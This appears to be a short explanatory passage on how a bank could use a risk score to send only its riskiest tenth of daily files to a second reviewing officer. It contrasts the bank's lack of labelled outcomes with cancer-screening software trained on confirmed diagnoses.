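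The example bank could copy the Swedish design. The law will require an officer to review each of its 400 daily files, which takes 40 hours. Adding a second officer to every file would double that to 80 hours, but adding one to only the riskiest tenth would bring it to 44. The bank would have difficulty identifying that tenth because it seldom finds out which of its customers were front companies, whereas the developers of the screening software could train it on scans from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. The bank would have to test its risk score on planted files and past investigations before using it to choose which files get a second officer.
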